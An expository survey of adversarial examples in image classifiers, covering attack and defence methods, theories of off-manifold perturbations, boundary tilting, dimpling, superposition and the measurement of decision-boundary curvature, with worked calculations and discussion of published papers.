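# Adversarial examples and the geometry of neural network representations: curvature, manifolds and detection

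## Adversarial examples and the spaces in which their geometry is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and images remain the usual test bed because every pixel of a photograph can change a little without a person noticing. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by moving each input value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

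A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A classifier divides that space into regions with different labels, and an adversarial example is a point close to a correctly labelled image but across a border. Researchers have asked what the border looks like near ordinary images, how a network stretches and bends the space around them, and whether adversarial inputs have unusual positions in the network's internal representations. Some of this work tries to explain why adversarial examples exist, and some tries to detect them. These goals differ because a geometric property may be present in every network and still be useless for detecting adversarial examples.

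### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

A classifier is a function that assigns one of K labels to each input x. A neural network computes this function in layers, each of which applies a simple operation (typically weighted sums followed by a fixed nonlinear function) to the outputs of earlier layers. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input. The last layer produces one score per class, and these scores, z₁ to z_K, are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

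p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax preserves order, so the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class y.

A norm measures the size of the change δ that an attacker adds to x. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that δ may have. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value change by about 3% of its range from 0 to 1. The choice of norm strongly affects which changes are allowed.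 A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values is within this budget, but its ℓ2 norm is 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the same images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such norm measures human perception perfectly.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) presents two ways of posing the attacker's problem. The attacker can look for the shortest δ that changes the label, whose length is the distance from x to the boundary. Or the attacker can fix ε and look for the δ no longer than ε that raises the loss most. Unlike the first problem, which depends only on the boundary, the second also depends on the loss.

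### Why small changes add up

Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of the 3,072 input values, with every weight equal to +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each value by up to ε = 8/255, about 0.0314. Raising the values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights by ε adds 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314 to the logit per value, or about 0.96 in total.

If a coin toss decides each sign instead, the contributions mostly cancel. Their average is zero, and their typical total is √3072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. The random and aligned changes have the same size in both norms, yet the aligned one moves the logit 55 times as far. Fewer than one random sign pattern in ten million would raise the logit by 0.1 or more.

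Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the aligned change moves the logit by εmn. This effect grows in proportion to n while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε, whereas the effect of a random change grows only with √n. A linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under the aligned change at ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks share this weakness because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The same arithmetic explains why training on random noise gives little protection. A deeper network they trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples.

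Carlini and Wagner tested how linear networks are between an image and its adversarial counterpart by moving along the straight line between the two, for 1,000 test images on each of two datasets. The logit of the wrong class rose almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested linearity more strictly. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a very large number of small regions, so if the linear account held literally, an image and its adversarial counterpart would share a region. They did not, and the line towards the adversarial example showed more nonlinearity than lines in random directions. The paper treats this as a refutation, which seems too strong, because the logit can stay nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions if its slope changes little from one to the next. The linear account,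 in which many small effects add up, is still a good approximation, and the various measures of curvature are meant to quantify the departures from exact linearity.

### Attacks and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

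x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

On a linear classifier this is precisely the aligned change of the worked example.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, but the end points lay far apart and roughly at right angles to one another. So an image has many adversarial examples in very different directions, and a detector has to handle all of them.

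The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change δ that makes the network output a chosen wrong label t. It minimises the size of δ plus a constant c times a penalty, which is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the logit of t. The attack continues past the decision boundary until the logit of t leads by a margin κ, which the attacker sets to control how confident the network is in the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks protected by defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5%.

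*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third, FAB, searches for nearby boundary points, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. In tests on more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

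FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack are normally white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks that access and builds adversarial examples on another model, because these often fool the target too. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, including any detector.

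Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights: the average over training examples of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a white-box PGD attack of 20 steps at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack was generated on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it was generated on a copy trained only on clean images. The network's measured robustness therefore depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Adversarial training also changes a network's curvature, so a measurement made on an ordinary network may not hold for a defended one.

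In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack, had 73.71% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Wu, Song and colleagues report their own measurement of 74.97% robust accuracy for a different architecture in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

An ordinary network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the leaderboard's defended models at this budget score on average 7.6 points lower on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The highest robust accuracy it reports for the leaderboard is 75.28%, for a model called MeanSparse. RobustBench now lists that model at 73.10%, after an attack with a version of PGD that works around the component the model's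 designers had added.

### Three places to measure geometry

The decision boundary and the loss are both defined on input space, but a flat loss around an image doesn't prove that the boundary is far away. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 preserves their order, so the labels and the boundary stay the same. But on correctly classified images, the softmax probability of the right class goes to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model whose loss gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. PGD failed because it had no direction to follow, and it worked far better once they divided the logits by a constant.

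Geometry can also be measured on the map from inputs to representations. At each input, the map's matrix of first derivatives gives how far, and in which direction, a layer's representation moves for any tiny change in the input. A large movement suggests sensitivity, but it need not change the label. Suppose the last layer compares two classes by a weighted sum of the representation, with weight vector v. A long movement at right angles to v doesn't change the difference between the two logits, while a short one along v can flip the label. Measuring how much a network stretches its inputs therefore doesn't show how near the boundary is, unless one also knows how the stretch lines up with v.

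Geometry can also be measured in the cloud of representations, the set of vectors collected from one layer when several thousand images are run through the network. Researchers study the distances, neighbours and density of these vectors. They often assume that clean data lie near a low-dimensional set, the data manifold, either in input space or in a cloud like this. The cloud's shape depends partly on choices that have no effect on the classifier. In a ReLU network, the most common design, each hidden unit outputs either zero or a positive weighted sum. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves every logit unchanged for every input, so the decision boundary and the loss also stay the same. But ordinary distances in that layer now depend mostly on that one unit, and a point's nearest neighbours may change. Goodfellow and colleagues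 saw a related effect in training. When they perturbed hidden layers by a fixed amount, unbounded activations grew very large, which made the perturbation small by comparison.

Where adversarial representations lie also depends on the attack that produced them. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves points near it, while a Carlini-Wagner attack with a high κ may leave them deep among the clean images of the wrong class. If an experiment finds adversarial representations in a sparse area, this may be partly because of where the attack stopped. A changed label guarantees that the last representation has crossed the final layer's linear decision boundary, but the point could still be in a sparse area or among many clean images, and detection depends on which.

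A finding about the boundary also doesn't, by itself, provide a way to detect adversarial examples. The boundary near an image has the same curvature whether or not anyone attacks that image. A detector needs a quantity that it can compute from a single input and that differs between clean and altered inputs.

### How to score a detector

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input as adversarial when the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, most papers report the AUC, the area under the curve of true against false positive rates. The AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect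 separation.

A detector with a high AUC can still flag many clean inputs. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% detection, which is the fraction of clean inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of adversarial inputs. If clean and adversarial scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 90% corresponds to a false positive rate of about 43% at that threshold, an AUC of 95% to about 25%, and an AUC of 99% to about 5%.

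Even a 5% false positive rate may be too high where attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector catches 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and flags 4,995 clean ones, so about one alarm in 54 is real. Each of these rates also describes the detector's performance only on a particular collection of adversarial inputs, made by particular attacks at a particular budget. An attacker who knows the detector can search for inputs unlike any in that collection.

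## Whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

Most lists of 3,072 numbers look like static when displayed as a picture. Photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of all such lists, and according to the manifold hypothesis this part lies close to a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. A small change to a photograph could then easily move it off the surface, where a network trained only on photographs was never trained to give the right labels. Several explanations of adversarial examples build on this idea. It also suggests detecting them by flagging any input that is too far from the surface.

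### Tangent directions, normal directions and codimension

A manifold of dimension k is a set that looks like flat k-dimensional space when one zooms in far enough on any of its points. A curve has dimension 1, and the surface of a ball has dimension 2, even though the ball sits in three-dimensional space. The tangent directions at a point are those in which one can start to move without leaving the manifold, and the normal directions are at right angles to all of them. Turning the head or dimming the light moves a photograph of a face along the manifold, while adding faint static moves it off.

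A k-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space has d − k independent normal directions at each point, and this number is its codimension. If CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, lay on a 30-dimensional manifold, its codimension would be 3,042. A change in a random direction would then have on average 30/3,072, or about 1%, of its squared length in tangent directions and the other 99% in normal directions, which lead off the manifold.

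The first premise of the off-manifold argument is that natural images lie near a manifold of high codimension. Training fits the network's labels only near that manifold, so the position of the decision boundary elsewhere is mostly a by-product. A small change can move an image off the manifold, because almost every direction leads away from it. The conclusion is that the errors attackers find lie off the manifold.

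By this argument, random noise should also fool networks, since it too moves images off the manifold, but most networks tolerate a lot of it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that in a slice of input space along two random directions, the boundary usually appears far from the image. A fuller explanation would also have to show why the boundary is close in a few particular directions normal to the manifold.

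### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) offer one explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Suppose all images lie on a single line in a plane, with cats to the right of zero, dogs to the left, and no image closer to zero than 1. A linear classifier has a straight boundary perpendicular to its weight vector. If the weight vector points along the data line, the boundary crosses the line at a right angle, and the nearest images are at distance 1 from it. If the weight vector is at 85° to the data line, the boundary can still cross at zero, so every image keeps its label. But the boundary is now almost parallel to the line, and the nearest images are only cos 85° = 0.087 from it. The shortest attack is less than a tenth as long as before and is almost perpendicular to the data line.

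Real data vary at least a little in most directions, so tilting the boundary usually reduces accuracy. Tanay and Griffin calculated this loss for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Tilting the weight vector from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels. The same tilt brings the boundary closer to a point one unit along the high-variance direction, from 0.99 units away to 0.16. They argue that overfitting tilts the boundary and that stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) reduces the tilt.

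They also objected to the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues. An aligned change adds more to a logit as the number of pixels grows, but the logit of the unaltered image grows too. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so high dimension alone didn't make the classifier more fragile.

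*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary. In its experiments, training against a stronger attack brought adversarial examples closer to their projections onto the image manifold. If the conjecture is right, adversarial examples for an adversarially trained network are harder to detect by their distance from the manifold.

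### Codimension and the tube around the data

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) modeled each class as a manifold. To have no adversarial examples, a classifier must correctly label every point within ε of each manifold. These points form a tube, which has all d dimensions of the surrounding space even though the manifold has only k. Adversarial training uses only points in balls of radius ε around the training images, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that in high codimension these balls fill almost none of the tube.

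If the training points form a grid on a flat two-dimensional sheet, just fine enough that the balls of radius ε around them cover the sheet, then by the paper's bound the balls cover at most π/d of the tube's volume. That is 31% in 10 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072. The balls cover so little because nearly all of the tube's volume lies almost ε from the sheet, and a ball of radius ε reaches that far only directly above its own centre.

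This result concerns volume and doesn't show how a trained network labels the rest of the tube. The theory assumes correct labels inside the balls and allows any label outside them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is also correct well beyond the balls. In one of the paper's constructions, it needs at least 2^(k/2) times fewer training examples for the same robustness, or more than 32,000 times fewer if k is 30. High codimension leaves a large volume where errors could occur, but whether they do depends on the learning algorithm.

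### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that the decision boundary follows the image manifold instead of merely crossing it at a shallow angle. Early in training, the boundary quickly moves very close to the manifold, which they call clinging. It then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's scores change steeply in directions perpendicular to the manifold, so an image very near the boundary can still get a confident label. The same steepness lets an attacker change the label with a very small perturbation.

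They observed both phases in a two-layer network trained on points along a line in a plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions. Their model also explains why the perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as guacamole doesn't look like guacamole: it is roughly perpendicular to the direction in which real pictures of guacamole lie. In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the boundary has to turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. This makes training harder and can reduce accuracy on clean images.

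The three-dimensional picture is misleading about random noise, because a sheet in three dimensions has only one normal direction, so half of all random steps off it go towards the boundary. With 3,042 normal directions, a random step typically has only about 1/√3042, or 1.8%, of its length in the direction that leads straight to the boundary. A boundary can therefore lie close to the data and still be hard to reach by adding noise.

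Tilting and dimpling imply different shapes for the decision boundary. A tilted flat boundary gets farther from the images with distance from where it crosses the data. A dimpled boundary stays close to images everywhere and has to bend wherever the class changes.

### Errors on a known manifold

An attack can also succeed without leaving the manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a data set whose manifold is known exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere it came from. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack was a version of PGD that put the point back on its own sphere after each step, so the point could neither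 leave the manifold nor change its true class. It still found misclassified points, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that errors on a high-dimensional sphere can't be far from typical points. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

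Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of at most 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows at most 0.23. Making 100,000 times fewer errors therefore little more than doubles the distance. Sixty networks of three different designs all came close to this limit during training.

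A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, separated the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data. With one million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes were too long or too short, so its boundary cut through the spheres. The classification of a typical point depends on all 500 axes, so their errors cancel out, but an attacker can move a point along the axes with the largest errors.

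Gilmer and colleagues were pessimistic about detecting adversarial examples. On the spheres, most errors of an accurate classifier are close to a correctly classified point, whether or not an attacker produced them, so no property of a misclassified point would reveal tampering.

Unlike the set of natural images, a sphere in 500 dimensions has codimension 1, so all but one of the independent directions open to an attacker run along the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell add that the experiment sampled the spheres too sparsely.

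The bound also fails for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits, and digits were on average 6.59 away from it. They were only 1.3 away from the errors of an ordinary network with 0.7% test error, so the data alone don't force errors to be that close. Another hypothetical region, placed along a direction in which digits barely vary, contained 0.01% of the digits but was on average only 0.084 away. Tilting likewise produces a classifier that mislabels almost no natural images even though nearly every image is close to an error.

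### Adversarial examples built on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for both kinds of error in images. They made one data set by applying random shifts, rotations and other distortions to the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, so they knew its manifold. They attacked a classifier with ordinary PGD and searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at right angles. They found the same for handwritten characters from EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours.

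Random noise would give nearly the same result, which weakens this evidence. An EMNIST image has 784 values, so a random change has on average only 50/784, or about 6%, of its squared length inside a 50-dimensional subspace. Its distance from the subspace is about 97% of its full length. The measurement shows that the direction of an attack depends little on the manifold, but it doesn't show that leaving the manifold makes attacks work.

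Stutz and colleagues built on-manifold adversarial examples by changing an image's latent variables rather than its pixels. Latent variables are the few numbers from which a generator produces an image. For the letters, the latent variables were the settings of the distortions. For EMNIST, clothing and faces, they trained a separate generative network for each class, so that an altered image would keep its true class. They then used PGD to search for a small change in the latent variables that caused the classifier to mislabel the image. They found such examples on all four data sets, although these were much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

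Stutz and colleagues treat on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on inputs that could have appeared in a test set. Training on them improved accuracy on clean images. But when more training data raised a network's clean accuracy, its robustness to ordinary adversarial examples hardly changed. Gilmer and colleagues' link between test error and distance therefore seems to apply to errors on the manifold, but not to most of the adversarial examples that PGD finds in images. Those usually lie off the manifold, as the off-manifold argument claims, but adversarial examples also exist on it.

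### Predictive features that people don't notice

The accounts above assume that attacks use directions in which natural data hardly vary, or which carry no information about the class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that attacks exploit patterns in images that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. A network learns these non-robust features because they improve its accuracy.

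Shamir and colleagues describe the key experiment in a simplified form with two classes. The experimenters train a network on cats and guacamole, then alter every training image so that the network gives it the wrong label. They train a second network on only the altered images, with those wrong labels. Although every label in this new training set looks wrong to a person, the second network labels a large share of the original test images correctly, as if it had learned about cats and guacamole from the perturbations.

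Tilting alone can't explain this result. In the earlier example with the classifier at 85°, suppose a cat is at +1 on the data line and a dog is at −1. An attack that mirrors the cat across the boundary moves it to 0.985 along the line and 0.174 off it, where it is labeled "dog". The dog moves to the opposite point and is labeled "cat". A new maximum-margin linear classifier trained on these points would separate them mainly by their position along the line, so it would mislabel both original images. Deep networks learn differently from such a classifier, but the example shows that a tilted boundary isn't enough to produce the result.

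The dimpled manifold does offer an explanation. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance s below the cats and s above the guacamole. The attack moves the cats down by 2s and the guacamole up by 2s. The second network's boundary must then pass below the raised guacamole, now labeled "cat", and above the lowered cats. If it is again a distance s from the training images, it ends up where the first boundary was. Shamir and colleagues note that this needn't contradict the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues.

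The two views predict different directions for adversarial perturbations. If attacks exploit non-robust features, perturbations should point in directions in which natural images of different classes differ, if only slightly. An adversarial example would then be unusual because its faint features indicate a different class from its obvious ones. If the dimpled manifold view is right, perturbations can point in directions in which natural images don't vary at all.

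### Interference between features in superposition

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. Many researchers assume that a network represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. It can store more than m features if their directions overlap, which works because most features are absent from any given image. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference. When feature i is active with strength a_i, the reading of feature j changes by a_i times the dot product of the two directions.

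On natural images few features are active, so the total interference is small. An attacker can instead change many features slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that their effects on the target feature add up. If 50 features each have a dot product of 0.1 with the target feature and the attacker changes each by 0.1, the target feature's measured value changes by 0.5. The same arithmetic applies in the linear account, with pixels in place of features.

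Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't control superposition or measure it directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active features. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 features on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351, but images attacked with FGSM activated only 128. So even if interference has a visible effect on the activations, the size of that effect depends on the attack.

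Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition with a bottleneck, a narrow layer just before the final classification. They first used an artificial task in which they could recompute the true class after any change. When the bottleneck had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, but networks with narrower bottlenecks were vulnerable. Attacks transferred between networks that arranged their features similarly. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 5% when the data had no correlations.

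They then trained vision transformers to classify CIFAR-10 images. For each attack, they used the overlaps between class directions in the last layer to predict its side effects on the eight classes other than the true class and the target. With a bottleneck of 2 units, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With 5 units, the correlation was 0.59 and clean accuracy was 87.4%, and with 10 units they were 0.16 and 89.3%. Without a bottleneck, the correlation ranged from 0.14 under the weakest regularisation tested to 0.79 under the strongest. The overlaps explain attacks on compressed networks much better than attacks on wider ones. Features in earlier layers may also interfere, but this test doesn't measure that. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples,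 not that it is necessary.

They expect attacks of this kind to be off-manifold because the attacks activate features in combinations that natural images don't produce. Each feature could then have an ordinary value while the combination is rare, so a detector would have to examine many features together.

### Which manifold?

For the spheres and the generated letters, the researchers know which points are on the manifold because they made the data. Nobody knows the manifold for photographs, so "off-manifold" means far from some model of the data, and the result depends on the model chosen. On EMNIST, if the model is a subspace through 50 neighbours, the part of a random change perpendicular to the subspace has about 97% of the change's length. With 400 neighbours it has about 70%, and with 784 independent neighbours the subspace fills the whole space, so every possible image counts as on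 the manifold. Researchers also have to estimate the dimension k, for example from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance (the local intrinsic dimension).

The generative models that Stutz and colleagues trained also sometimes produced images off the true manifold, including a misshapen A, and the quality of their face generator limited the results on faces. Shamir and colleagues approximate the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They note that image compression works mainly by discarding some fine detail. Under this approximation, some of the real texture in a clean photograph counts as off-manifold.

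The choice of manifold model also affects the dispute about non-robust features. If these features are faint patterns that an autoencoder discards, an attack on them counts as off-manifold, but a more detailed model of the data could place the same attack along the manifold. A detector that measures distance from a fitted manifold depends on the model too, since a noisy or unusual photograph that has not been attacked may be just as far from that manifold as an adversarial example.

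## Curvature of the decision boundary

A tilted flat decision boundary and a dimpled one can lie equally close to an image, but only the dimpled one is curved. Measuring how much a trained network's boundary curves, and in which directions, is therefore a way to distinguish between such shapes. The measurements also help explain why networks tolerate random noise and why a single perturbation can fool a network on most images.

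### Principal curvatures and their sign

Suppose a network labels an image x as class i, and let j be another class. Let F = z_j − z_i be the difference between their logits, so that F is negative at x. The boundary between the two classes is the level set F = 0, a surface of n − 1 dimensions in an n-dimensional input space. At any point on the boundary, the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the surface and points away from the side where x lies.

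Take a direction v of length 1 that is tangent to the boundary at z, and slice the boundary with the plane that contains v and ∇F. The slice is a curve. After a distance t along v, the curve has moved away from its tangent line by some distance s, counted as positive towards the side of x. To second order, the condition that F stays at zero is

0 = −s|∇F| + ½t² vᵀHv

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F. So s = ½κt², with

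κ(v) = vᵀHv / |∇F|

This κ is the curvature of the boundary in direction v, and 1/κ is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at z. The boundary bends towards x and partly wraps around it when κ is positive, and bends away from x when κ is negative. The curvature of the same piece of boundary therefore has opposite signs for inputs on opposite sides.

If z is the boundary point nearest to x, at distance ρ, then no curvature at z can exceed 1/ρ, because a boundary that bent more sharply towards x would come closer to x than z does. Negative curvature, where the boundary bends away from x, has no such limit.

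The first principal curvature is the largest value of κ over all tangent directions. The second is the largest value among directions perpendicular to the first direction, and so on, giving n − 1 principal curvatures in total. They are the eigenvalues of the shape operator, a linear map that takes each tangent direction to the rate at which the boundary's unit normal turns in that direction. On a flat boundary the normal never turns, so every principal curvature is zero.

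The unit normal is ∇F/|∇F|. Differentiating it along v gives Hv/|∇F| plus a multiple of ∇F, which comes from the change in the gradient's length. The matrix

P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ/|∇F|²

removes the component of a vector along ∇F and leaves tangent vectors as they are. Applying it removes the extra term, so the shape operator is PHP/|∇F|. As a matrix, this has n rows and columns, although the boundary has only n − 1 dimensions. Its remaining eigenvalue belongs to the normal direction and is always zero. It isn't a curvature.

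A sphere of radius r is a simple check. Let F = |x|² − r². On the sphere the gradient 2x has length 2r, and H is twice the identity matrix. So PHP/|∇F| = 2P/(2r) = P/r, which has n − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1/r and one equal to zero. Every slice through the centre is a circle of radius r, so 1/r is the correct curvature.

### A dispute over the formula

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, argue that earlier papers calculated boundary curvature incorrectly. They instead treat the boundary as a graph, in which one input coordinate is a function of the other n − 1, and derive a shape operator with n − 1 rows and columns. They say projecting the Hessian can't give the right result. They tested the competing formulas on spheres in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions with radii of 0.1, 1 and 10. Their own formula was correct to within rounding error.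 For the projected-Hessian formula PHP/|∇F|, which they attribute to a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, they report a mean error on the unit sphere of 0.5 in 2 dimensions, 0.2 in 5 and 0.1 in 10.

The zero eigenvalue accounts for all of this error. The formula gets the other n − 1 eigenvalues right but gives 1/r instead of 0 for that one, so the average error over all n eigenvalues is 1/(rn). All nine errors in the table equal this value.

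The two formulas are equivalent. If we rotate the axes so that the last one points along the gradient at z, the graph's first derivatives vanish at z. The operator that Paiton and colleagues derive then reduces, up to sign, to the block of H for the other n − 1 axes, divided by |∇F|. This is PHP/|∇F| without its row and column of zeros. Paiton and colleagues concede that earlier papers may have computed the right curvature for the cases those papers studied.

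Their criticism applies more strongly to a variant of the formula. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) gives P as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which is a projection only if the gradient has length 1. On the sphere, the n − 1 tangent eigenvalues are still 1/r, but the one along the normal becomes (1 − 4r²)²/r. On other surfaces, second derivatives along the normal can distort the remaining eigenvalues too. This may be only a misprint, since the text describes P as the projection onto the tangent space.

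The errors that Paiton and colleagues report for this variant are nevertheless far too large. On unit spheres in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, they report errors of about 24, 72 and 150, whereas the printed formula gives 4, 1.6 and 0.8. Their figures fit a calculation that subtracts the single number |∇F|² from every entry of the identity matrix, so their test code probably used an inner product where the formula has an outer product.

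ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, which makes the curvature of their decision boundaries hard to measure in practice. Their logits are linear within each small region, so the Hessian H is zero almost everywhere and the boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Comparing the gradients at two nearby points gives an average curvature, but the result depends on the distance between the points. Paiton and colleagues instead trained networks with ELU units, a smoother alternative to ReLU, and found little change in clean or adversarial accuracy.

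### Why random noise rarely reaches the boundary

In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random step's length points towards a flat boundary, so random noise has to be about √d·ρ long to reach one at distance ρ. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, also considered an attacker who chooses the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The projection of the boundary's normal onto this subspace has about √(m/d) of the normal's length, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m)·ρ long. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation is only about ten times as long as the shortest attack, and a person may still not notice it.

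Curvature can make this estimate inaccurate. At a distance of t = √(d/m)·ρ, the boundary is ½κt² = ½κρ²d/m away from its tangent plane. This gap is small compared with ρ only if κρ is well below 2m/d. For a CIFAR-10 image with ρ = 0.1 and noise in a single random direction, t is 5.5, and a curvature of just 0.0065 would produce a gap of 0.1, equal to ρ.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that the estimate holds, up to constants, when κρ is below roughly 0.2m/d. At each point on the boundary, they take the largest ball that touches the point and fits inside the region on either side. Their κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, which is different from a principal curvature. A single sharp bend anywhere on the boundary between two classes can therefore violate their condition.

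They tested the estimate on four networks, with 1,000 images each and subspaces ranging from the whole space down to 1% of its dimensions. The measured distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times √(d/m)·ρ. They didn't compute κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. In two-dimensional slices, though, the boundaries looked nearly straight, except where borders between different pairs of classes met.

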